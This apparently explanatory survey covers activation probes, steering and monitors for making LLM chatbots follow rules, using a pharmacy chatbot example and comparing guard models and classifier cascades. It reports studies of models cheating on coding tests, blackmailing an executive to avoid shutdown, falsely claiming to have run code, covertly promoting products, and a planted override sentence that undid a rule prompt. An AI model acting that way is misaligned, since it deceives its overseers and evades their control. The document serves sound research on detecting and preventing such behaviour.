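Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less only at the stricter limits. The optimised vector had the best overall results, but other interventions also eliminated cheating in these runs. An observed rate of 0% in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so 60 runs are too few to rank the best vectors against each other or against the prompt. The rise from 75% to 82% in solved problems amounts to four more runs and may also be due to chance.

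Capping had no clear advantage over plain addition in this study, whereas Herbster and colleagues found that selective steering did have one in conversation. The steering strengths here may have been too low for either method to harm the model's abilities.

The specification direction is the most interesting one for a company with its own rules, but it probably encodes a general attitude of caution rather than the rules themselves. When the researchers used an interpretability tool to list the words this direction most promotes, the top five were forms of "compliance", "refuse" and "disclaimer". They did not test whether a direction from a very different specification would have worked as well, so a pharmacy could not assume that such a direction would enforce its dosing rule in particular.

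Pushing the model away from the hacking direction also makes it slightly more likely to finish its turn, because the sentences that decline a hack often come just before the model gives up and submits. Part of the fall in cheating may therefore come from the model submitting a failing program sooner.

Meek and colleagues argue for using vectors, even though a prompt does so well, because prompts are fragile. They added one sentence to the user's message, supposedly from the task's owner, saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule to the contrary did not apply. This undid most of the improvement from the specification. However, they did not test the steered models with the same sentence, so the experiment does not show that steering is more robust.

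The directions had some effect outside programming. On 309 written tasks that invite a model to exploit a flawed grading method, the model did so 42% of the time. Subtracting the hacking direction lowered this to 28%. An optimised vector with new target sentences lowered it to 6%, but at that strength 11% of the answers were degenerate, up from 4%. The researchers needed 91 further tasks to choose new strengths and limits. All these results come from one model.

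### Deciding once, from the prompt

Capping decides whether to intervene at every token, but a program can also decide once, before the answer begins. Lee, Padhi and colleagues published an early version of this approach in 2024, called conditional activation steering. As Meek and colleagues summarise it, the program compares the prompt's activation with a "condition" direction and, if they are similar enough, adds a fixed vector throughout the answer. Earlier steering applied the vector to every request.

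*Persona-Vector Routing*, by Imran and Chatterjee, applied the same idea to hallucination, the confident statement of false information. They projected the activation at the prompt's last token onto a hallucination direction, and a small classifier used the projection to estimate the risk. The model answered low-risk prompts normally, but for high-risk prompts the program steered it against that direction as it wrote.

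With steering, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, rose from 38.6% to 51.2%, and its average response time fell by about 8%. Steering adds computation, so the responses may have been faster because they were shorter. The gains were smaller on Mistral-7B.

A single decision about whether to intervene takes little compute and leaves low-risk answers unchanged, but a false alarm affects the whole answer. The decision also can't account for problems that appear later. For example, a customer might ask an innocent question about storing medicine, and the chatbot's fourth sentence might include a dose the customer didn't ask for.

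### Why a readable direction may not control behaviour

Steering along a direction found by a probe often changes a model's behaviour less than expected, because the direction can vary with the behaviour even though later layers make little use of it. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, and warming a thermometer's bulb changes the reading without warming the room.

Ghosh (November 2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, using probes that predict whether a model treats a statement as true. Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. They said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at that time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes moved in the same direction, as one would expect if the probed signal produced the answers.

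Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, which shrank the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. The readings of a probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Most of the persona's influence must have come about in some other way. Ghosh is less certain how, and tested only linear probes.

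*Emotion steering moves cheat* describes a similar failure with Gemma-2-2B, a small model. The model had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again, but it could fake a pass by changing a setting. Without steering, it cheated in 26% of runs. Steering towards "calm and confident" raised this to 44%, and steering the other way lowered it to 4%.

The experimenter also trained probes on the model's responses to predict cheating, and subtracted the probes' directions while the model wrote. This should have reduced cheating if the directions controlled the decision. In five of six comparisons, the cheating rate changed by at most 10 percentage points, according to both language models judging the answers. Each condition had only 30 to 50 runs, and the judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in any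 one condition.

Steering that worked in one scenario did not work in another. In a second scenario, where the model could copy the solution from a file, the same "calm and confident" setting lowered cheating from 46% to 8%. An operator who had tuned the direction on one scenario would have steered the wrong way in the other.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that Gemma 3 12B's decision to blackmail an executive could be read from its activations, but standard steering along the direction for that decision did not control it. Steering along a nearby direction, from calm to desperate, did. By contrast, the preference probe in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* both predicted and controlled Gemma-3-27B's choices.

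Training a probe to classify can also make it a poor tool for steering. Suppose following a rule raises only the first of two activation values, while the length of an answer raises both equally. The best classifier subtracts the second value from the first, because this cancels the effect of length. Steering along that direction would raise the first value and lower the second, even though the second is unrelated to the rule. A difference of means avoids this problem if the compliant and violating examples are equally long.

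The pharmacy should therefore test steering separately from detection. It could generate three sets of answers to new questions: one without steering, one steered along the dosing direction, and one steered along random directions at the same strength. Pharmacists would then compare the answers without knowing which set each came from. If the dosing direction does no better than the random ones, the pharmacy can still use the probe to trigger a prepared reply or call a pharmacist, since neither action depends on steering.

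## What a model's own activations add beyond its text

A probe that fails at steering can still trigger a prepared reply, but it is only worth building if it detects something that a reader of the conversation would miss. The model computes its activations from the text, so anyone with the same model and the full transcript can recompute them. The activations therefore contain no extra information, but they may make some things much easier to detect than they are from the words alone.

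A model's activations add the most when the same answer can have different causes. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm fairly sure I can take these on an empty stomach," and the chatbot agrees. The transcript doesn't show whether the chatbot would have said so anyway or agreed only because the customer seemed sure.

### Did a hint change the answer?

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) gave four open models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They ran each prompt with and without a hint, such as the user's opinion that the post's author was in the wrong. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

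Let $q^*$ be the answer the hint favours and $q_c$ the model's answer without the hint. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the answer $q^*$ after seeing the hint, and labelled them

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_c \neq q^* \quad \text{(the hint changed the answer)} \\ 0 & \text{if } q_c = q^* \quad \text{(the model would have given it anyway).} \end{cases}$$

Every transcript therefore shows a model agreeing with the hint. The hint had changed the answer in 19% to 30% of the transcripts, depending on the model.

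The monitor is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model it monitors. It stays off while the model reads the prompt and answers. A special token then switches it on, and the model receives the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" The adapted model can use everything stored at every layer during the conversation, but cannot change it. The monitor's score comes from the probabilities the adapted model gives to "Yes" and "No".

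The researchers tested whether such a monitor can use activations as well as words by either adding a random vector to one model's activations or subtracting it. Monitors learned to report whether the vector had been added or subtracted, although the text contained no clue.

They then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each conversation. Each monitor still had to predict the label from the original run.

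- **Paraphrased:** another model rewrote the forum post in different words with the same meaning.
- **Serialised:** the text stayed the same, but the whole conversation appeared inside one user message, like a quoted document.
- **System-prompted:** the text and the turns stayed the same, but a system prompt at the start explained that this was a replay of an earlier conversation.

| AUROC on the forum posts | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
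|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gap between answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, system-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations gave the best result for every model, but their lead over the strongest altered version was only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the confidence interval for that lead included zero.

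A second task gave similar results. The models accepted or rejected a proposed code change, and the material they retrieved included a planted claim that a human reviewer had already approved it. Monitors on the original activations reached 0.94 for Qwen3 14B and 0.80 for Gemma 4 12B, each about 0.01 higher than the best altered version. The researchers left out the two larger models because they accepted or rejected almost every change.

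These results show that the model's activations when it rereads a conversation are almost as informative as those from the original run. An operator could therefore score logged conversations later with little loss of accuracy, though this requires another forward pass. The results do not show that a monitor reading only the text would do as well, because all the monitors used activations from the same model.

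### The gap between the two answers

The method in the second row of the table uses only the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers when the model replied, so it needs no training and no activations. A small difference counts as evidence that the hint changed the answer.

A simple model suggests why this works. Let $m_0$ be the log-probability of the hinted answer minus that of the other answer when there is no hint, and suppose the hint adds an amount $b$. The gap with the hint is then

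$$m = m_0 + b.$$

The hint changed the answer if $m_0$ was negative, or equivalently if $m < b$. If every hint added exactly 3, a threshold of 3 would classify every case correctly. A model that started at −1 would end at 2, below the threshold, and one that started at 4 would end at 7, above it. Real hints vary in strength, so a fixed threshold can misclassify cases, especially when $m_0$ is close to zero. A model that started at 0.2 and was pushed by only 2.5 would end at 2.7, so the threshold would wrongly count its answer as changed.

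Rewording the question is also most likely to change the model's answer in these borderline cases. Oldfield and colleagues looked separately at posts whose original and paraphrase had different labels, which made up 13% to 17% of the test cases. The model had followed the hint in both versions, so its answers without the hint must have differed. Every predictor did worse on these posts, and the AUROC of the probability gap was up to 0.275 lower than on the other posts. The monitors on original activations did best for all four models, often by a larger margin than on the full test set.

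In these cases, two versions of a post with the same meaning have different labels, so the meaning is a poor guide to the label. A monitor needs information about how the model processed this exact wording in this exact setting, and the original activations record that most directly. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know why the original activations help.

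The probability gap was also unreliable on the code reviews, scoring 0.56 for Qwen3 14B but 0.82 for Gemma 4 12B, where it was slightly above the trained monitor. The gap suits decisions with a fixed set of short answers, such as whether a product needs a prescription, but a paragraph of advice from Mira has no single pair of probabilities to compare.

### Comparisons with text alone

A probe may get much of its accuracy from individual words, since activations encode those too. *The Illusion of Intent* reports this for linear probes that detect malicious intent in several language models. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words, which means the probes then usually ranked harmless prompts as more suspicious than malicious ones. A probe like this adds little to what a list of keywords could do, and it may well share the rule blindness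 of the compliance monitors.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared activation tools with a capable reader of the transcript. They collected surprising behaviour from real conversations, edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour remained. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 of 30.

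These experiments were used to build 1,294 claims about Gemma, each predicting that a particular edit would substantially change a particular behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus one of three tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools helped. Across all settings, they changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not benefit from the tools either.

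The tools' descriptions usually included both the prompt feature and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For edits that changed behaviour, one tool's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

The same kinds of tools did well in earlier tests on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide a secret. The secret stands out in those tests because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of the model's behavior is usually already in the text, where a good reader can find it.

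The adapters in Oldfield and colleagues' study had an easier task than Opus because they trained on thousands of labelled examples of a single question, whereas Opus had to draw conclusions from general descriptions. The activations may therefore contain causal information that current descriptions leave out. For a deployer with one specific question, training a monitor on labelled cases looks more promising than reading these descriptions.

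### Turning activations into sentences

One of the three tools was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser, $V$, receives a single activation $h$ and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor, $R$, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both models to minimise the average squared error:

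$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This formula does not require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised large departures from that starting point.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

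Descriptions of a model's activations can also suggest beliefs that the model does not state. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined and never wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions referred to a constructed scenario.

Nobody can check such a belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. They compared tests with real use, rewrote tests to be more realistic, and steered the model's awareness of being evaluated. The signs of suspicion in the descriptions rose and fell as predicted. The steering result is especially useful because it does not depend on differences between prompts, which can mislead a monitor. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that the linear probes it tested responded mostly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

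The descriptions often include false details. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that does not appear in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

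Even an accurate description of a model's activations may only repeat what is in the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model that saw only the text matched or beat earlier tools of this type on questions about features of the input. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models short accounts of the odd behaviour in four of the autoencoder case studies. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

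The method also takes too much compute to run on every token, because the verbaliser has the same architecture as the model it describes and writes several sentences about each activation. The pharmacy might use a verbaliser to investigate a few puzzling answers, but not to check every reply before a customer sees it.

### Training a model to report on itself

Asking the model directly was the weakest method in Oldfield and colleagues' forum test, but training a small adapter on the same question made it one of the strongest. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) extends this from one question to many by adding a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. An operator can question the observer at any point in a conversation without the assistant seeing the exchange.

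In the first stage of training, half of the examples require the observer to predict what the assistant will do next, and the researchers find the correct answer by sampling the assistant's replies. In the other half, a hidden system prompt gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The observer sees the reply without that system prompt and has to explain the assistant's behaviour. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions that the observer makes after reasoning in writing. Throughout both stages, the researchers also train the assistant to keep behaving as it did before.

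The observer was tested on five kinds of behaviour that its training had not covered: giving in to a user's opinion, answering falsely when a request sounds harmful, cheating on programming tests, lying about being human or having run code, and letting values influence numerical estimates.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but in the assistant's own role | 0.877 |
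| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| Larger outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

These scores come from the probabilities of immediate answers. When the observer reasoned first, it scored only 0.823, about the same as the outside model.

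A separate role may help because an assistant tends to stand by what it has written. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked, but the observer reported that the claim was false.

The researchers attribute part of the observer's lead to the weights it shares with the assistant, since two other models trained on the same data did much worse. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because those two models also scored well below the outside model without that training, so the training may have suited them badly. Karvonen and colleagues ran a more balanced test, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict both their own behaviour and the other's, and neither was better at predicting itself.

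Predicting a reply before the model writes it gives better evidence for internal access, because there is no reply to read yet. On 489 multiple-choice questions about upcoming replies, the activation oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63% and the outside model 48%. The oracle had trained on predicting behaviour, which may explain some of the difference.

Training the observer also changed the assistant. Questioning the new assistant directly scored 0.892, up from 0.776, and the researchers could not establish why. All these results come from one model, and the test of cheating had only 40 items. The hidden-trait training resembles persona monitoring, so the pharmacy could try asking an observer whether the chatbot still sounds like Mira. But none of the five tests measured whether a model stayed in an assigned character.

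### Whether models can introspect

A trained observer can be accurate without introspecting (detecting its own internal states) if it has learned how the assistant usually behaves. Researchers often test introspection by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes noticed and named the concept, but that this ability was highly unreliable.

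Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that experiments on model introspection need stricter controls. In one established test, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, but classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In another, models had to detect interference with their activations, but they could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the prompt. They may therefore have detected something unusual without identifying the change as internal.

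A model's words can also understate what its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to a Qwen model's activations while it processed earlier text. When questioned, the model output denials that it had noticed anything, but applying its unembedding step to intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Adding an accurate explanation of AI introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

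Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models and described the results as "fairly messy". Other explanations could account for much of the apparent introspection, and only the companies that own the most promising models can test them fully. The review leaves open whether the models introspect, so an operator should judge a model's self-reports by their measured accuracy on the task at hand, as with any other classifier.

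### When the internals are worth reading

The pharmacy's dosing rule depends on whether an answer names a dose, which a good text classifier can detect. For rules like this, the main advantage of an activation monitor is that it uses little compute.

Detecting hidden influences is a better reason to use activations. Suppose a supplier plants an instruction in a product description telling chatbots to recommend its brand. The resulting recommendation may look ordinary and break no written rule. The pharmacy could label examples by running the same questions with and without the instruction, then train a monitor as Oldfield and colleagues did. If the pharmacy already suspects a passage, it can test the influence directly by deleting the passage and rerunning the question. The monitor is useful when nobody knows which passage to delete, or when rerunning every conversation would cost too much.

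Activations may also reveal beliefs that a model doesn't state, such as a chatbot's suspicion that the pharmacy is testing it. Transcripts can't be reliably labeled for such beliefs, so the monitor's error rate remains unknown. The pharmacy could use the monitor's scores to choose which test conversations to repeat under more realistic conditions, but not to block answers.

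## Comparison with external classifiers, fine-tuning and prompting

The pharmacy can enforce its dosing rule without activations by writing the rule into the system prompt, fine-tuning the model on good answers, or having another model check each reply. Prompting and fine-tuning make violations rarer. To detect those that still occur, the pharmacy needs a guard model, an activation monitor or a judge (a general-purpose language model that gives a verdict on the text).

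| Option | Extra computation per answer | Labelled examples | Changing a rule | Access to the chatbot | Raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Processing the extra text | None | Edit the prompt | Text interface | No |
| Fine-tuning | None after training | A training set for the desired behaviour | Train again | Weights, or the provider's tuning service | No |
| Guard model | One pass through a separate model | None, or a few to set the threshold | Edit the policy if the guard accepts one, otherwise retrain it | Text only | Yes |
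| Judge | One pass, or many if it reasons first | None, or a few to test the question | Edit the question | Text only | Yes |
| Activation monitor | Almost none if the program keeps the activations | Tens to hundreds per rule | Usually new examples and a refit | Activations | Yes |

The difference in computation matters mainly to large services. Sadhu and colleagues timed three guard models at 32 to 45 milliseconds per case. At 45 milliseconds per answer, checking the pharmacy's 1,000 answers a day would take 45 seconds of processing. A service with 100 million answers a day would need about 52 processors running continuously, if each checked one answer at a time.

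Prompting is the easiest option to try and the quickest to revise. In the reward-hacking experiment, a written specification nearly eliminated cheating, but one contrary sentence in the user's message undid most of the improvement. The deployer also can't tell from a prompt alone when the model ignores it, so prompting still needs to be paired with a detector.

### Accuracy against guard models and judges

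On regulatory cases, the Internal Compliance Score appears to beat most alternatives. It had an AUROC of 0.952 across 20 domains, while four guard models and a judge model with 8 billion parameters scored between 0.735 and 0.908.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at original threshold | F1 after resetting the threshold | False alarms when catching 95% of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Compliance Score | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 12% |
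| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 | 40% |
| Judge (8B) | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.817 | 33% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 | 77% |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.656 | 68% |

Of two further guards, Latent Policy Guard, which accepts written rules, practically tied with the score at 0.943. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.643.

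The comparison is uneven because Sadhu and colleagues fitted their score to labelled pairs from each domain before testing it there. Developers had trained the four guards in the table to recognise harmful content, such as hate speech or instructions for violence, and nobody adapted them to rules about data retention or dormant bank accounts. With thresholds suited to harmful content, the guards caught only 6% to 21% of the regulatory violations, which explains most of their very low F1 scores. Resetting the thresholds with labelled cases from the same domains raised F1 to between 0.580 and 0.804. The score also leads in AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, most likely because it was fitted to examples from each domain.

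A second experiment removed that advantage. The researchers fitted one direction to ten of eleven collections of compliance and safety cases and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. The average AUROC was 0.728, the same as a bag-of-words model's. When the regulatory cases were left out, the AUROC was 0.783, better than Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier on such cases but well below Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the judge. A deployer with no labelled examples of its own would therefore do better with a good ready-made guard.

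The guards are also much better at catching the general harms they were built to detect. On two collections of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached AUROCs of 0.972 and 0.966, while a direction fitted to all eleven collections reached 0.687 and 0.624.

False alarms depend heavily on what users ask. The Internal Compliance Score wrongly flagged 18% of 1,000 ordinary instructions, while WildGuard flagged 0.3% and Qwen3Guard 0.1%. But the score had the fewest false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous, flagging 33%, compared with 57% for Qwen3Guard and 75% for WildGuard. If a pharmacy fitted its monitor only to answers about medicines, the monitor might also wrongly flag replies about parking, so the pharmacy's compliant examples should include some routine replies.

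Small changes in how a deployer uses an external model can matter as much as the choice of model. WildGuard checks user prompts and chatbot responses separately, and presenting the regulatory cases as responses raised its AUROC from 0.785 to 0.875. In another set of tests, the judge was asked only whether "the request above" was harmful or unsafe. Its AUROC was 0.864 on jailbreak prompts but 0.179 on AIReg-Bench, far worse than guessing, because the question did not mention the relevant regulations. A judge's question is quick to edit, but a deployer should test the new version on labelled cases before relying on it.

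### Local examples or activations?

A monitor could beat a guard because activations are more informative than text, or simply because its developer trained it on the right kind of case. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for the second explanation in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, presented at the EACL conference. They trained linear probes on 500 labelled prompts from each of several domains, including finance, law and social media. They used linear discriminant analysis to choose the layer. This method looks for a direction that separates two groups widely relative to the spread within each group. They compared the probes with ready-made guards, which had no training on these domains.

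| Test set | Best guard (F1) | Probe on BERT (F1) | Probe on Llama 3.2 3B (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.875 | 0.955 | 0.990 |
| Law | 0.801 | 0.909 | 0.979 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.879 | 0.848 | 0.957 |
| Computer code | 0.647 | 0.752 | 0.964 |
| Prompt injection | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.874 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.668 | 0.688 | 0.744 |

The BERT column is the most informative. BERT is a small language model from 2018 that produces vectors for text and cannot hold a conversation. A probe on its activations still beat the best guard in 11 of the 12 policy areas tested, all except cybersecurity. An old text encoder with local examples was therefore usually better than a large guard without them. Probes on Llama's activations did better still, but Llama had not written the texts either. These results are evidence that local training and a better encoder help, but they provide little evidence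 on whether a chatbot's own activations are especially useful for judging its answers.

The probes were also fast, even though they had to run every text through a model. Classifying about 250,000 texts with Llama 3.2 3B took 751 seconds, or roughly 3 milliseconds per text, compared with 8 to 102 milliseconds for the guards. Choosing the layer took another 222 seconds. The study tested only single prompts, so it does not cover violations that develop over a conversation.

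The pharmacy can test the two explanations by training a small text classifier and an activation monitor on the same set of its own labelled answers, then comparing them on new answers. If they do equally well, the monitor's only advantage is its lower running cost.

### How fine-tuning differs

Fine-tuning changes the weights that determine what the model tends to write. The pharmacy could train its chatbot on hundreds of conversations in which Mira declines to name a dose, and the chatbot would then name doses less often. But fine-tuning does not produce a score that could flag the answers that still break the rule, so the pharmacy needs a separate check to find them. If the pharmacy changes the rule, it needs new training data, another training run and new tests of everything else the chatbot does.

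Fine-tuning affects any activation monitor already in place, because the monitor's direction was fitted to activations from the old weights. Refitting may not take much work. Sadhu and colleagues fitted new directions to nine models, including six fine-tuned versions, using ten pairs for each. AUROC was between 0.948 and 0.962, though they used additional labelled cases to choose the layer and threshold. A guard model doesn't need refitting because it processes only the text.

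Rozenfeld and colleagues compared their rule-based monitor, GAVEL, with other monitors, external services and two fine-tuning methods, circuit breakers and RepBending. Both methods train a model to stop producing harmful content, using an objective calculated from its activations. The test covered nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, election propaganda, racism and romance scams. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations let through, so guessing gives 50%.

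| Method | Type | Average balanced accuracy | Worst category | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Fine-tuning | 69% | 42% | 6% |
| RepBending | Fine-tuning | 87% | 50% | 2% |
| CAST | Activations | 59% | 24% | 60% |
| JBShield | Activations | 63% | 48% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 93% | 86% | 3% |
| Perspective (Google) | Moderation service | 55% | 49% | 2% |
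| OpenAI's moderation service | Moderation service | 69% | 50% | 0% |
| Plain activation classifier | Activations | 92% | 75% | 7% |
| GAVEL | Activations | 96% | 92% | 0% |

Activation-based monitors varied widely in performance. GAVEL had the highest average balanced accuracy in the table, while CAST and JBShield had two of the three lowest. CAST, the detection step of conditional activation steering, flagged most harmless conversations. JBShield, built to detect jailbreaks, had an AUROC of 0.01 on romance scams, so it ranked almost every harmless conversation as more suspicious than the scams.

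The external services and fine-tuned models failed mostly on kinds of misuse they were not built to handle. OpenAI's service was perfect on anti-LGBTQ content but no better than guessing on election propaganda and all three kinds of scam. RepBending reached 99% on phishing but 50% on election propaganda. A deployer whose rule resembles a standard safety category could expect much better results from these methods than their averages.

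GAVEL had an advantage in this test because its developers wrote its rules for these nine categories and generated the test conversations. They also measured the fine-tuned models indirectly, by putting each conversation into a single prompt, asking the model to repeat it, and counting a refusal as a detection. A model might repeat a scam message on request but decline to conduct a scam, or the reverse. The test therefore measures willingness to repeat text more than how well fine-tuning prevents misuse.

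As a judge of plain text, GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL when Rozenfeld and colleagues gave it the definitions behind their rules. Both caught 94% of the misuse, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 6% of harmless conversations, compared with 1% for GAVEL. Most of GPT-4's false alarms were in the election propaganda category, where it flagged 30% of the harmless conversations. Without the definitions it flagged none of them, but its detection rate in that category fell from 85% to 66%. The election propaganda definition may have been too broad, like the GAVEL rule for the same category.

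GAVEL clearly outperformed GPT-4 when the misuse was hard to see. When harmful material was scattered through a lot of harmless text, GPT-4's average detection rate fell to 23%, while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. In another test, a model covertly promoted a medical service while claiming to give neutral advice. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations and GPT-4 caught 24%, with almost no false alarms from either. This test is close to the pharmacy's worry about a supplier's hidden instruction. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model that judged the conversation in smaller pieces might do much better.

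### A probe first, then a classifier

A deployer can save compute and keep the accuracy of a separate, larger model by using a probe to select which answers that model checks. Anthropic tested this arrangement on a large scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

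A linear probe on Claude's own activations scores every exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe has to give a score before the answer is complete, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards an uncertain score throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the raw scores over 16 tokens and giving each position a weight in training that depends on its averaged score:

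$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

Positions that already look harmless get little weight, so the shared paragraph can keep a low score in both exchanges. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly. Averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm. In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

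The saving follows from a simple formula. If screening costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second classifier costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of exchanges reaches it, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2.$$

An earlier version screened all traffic with a separate model that used about a third as much compute as the second classifier, and sent about 10% of requests on to that classifier. If the second classifier uses $c_2$ compute per request, this version used an average of $(0.33 + 0.10)c_2 = 0.43c_2$. The probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of requests, so the average falls to about $0.055c_2$. The researchers also found this roughly eightfold reduction in practice.

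| System | Compute relative to previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

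Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. None found an attack that drew answers to all eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. At the rate for the version with two classifiers, one would expect 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts. The difference between 1.7 and one is too small to show that the probe made the system more robust.

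The reduction in cost is much better established. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first published version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the previous generation in the table had a similar overhead, the new system adds about 0.8%. The new system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate systems, at about 500 per million queries compared with 360. The researchers measured the new system's rate on a month of real traffic, in a trial that scored queries without blocking any.

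The probe would have been less suitable on its own. On about 7,000 attacks from earlier tests, it did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other, even though all had similar training data.

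These results concern one fixed subject, for which Anthropic had plenty of synthetic training data and could pay people to attack the system. The pharmacy could copy the arrangement but should not expect the same error rates. Suppose its monitor catches 95% of dosing violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant answers, and a judge then confirms 90% of the real violations and 10% of the false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 answers contain violations, the judge would check about 59 answers and confirm about 14, of which nine would be real violations. Without the judge, the pharmacy would have about 50 false alarms instead of five. But the two stages together would catch only about 86% of violations, less than either would alone.

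### When most of the traffic is suspicious

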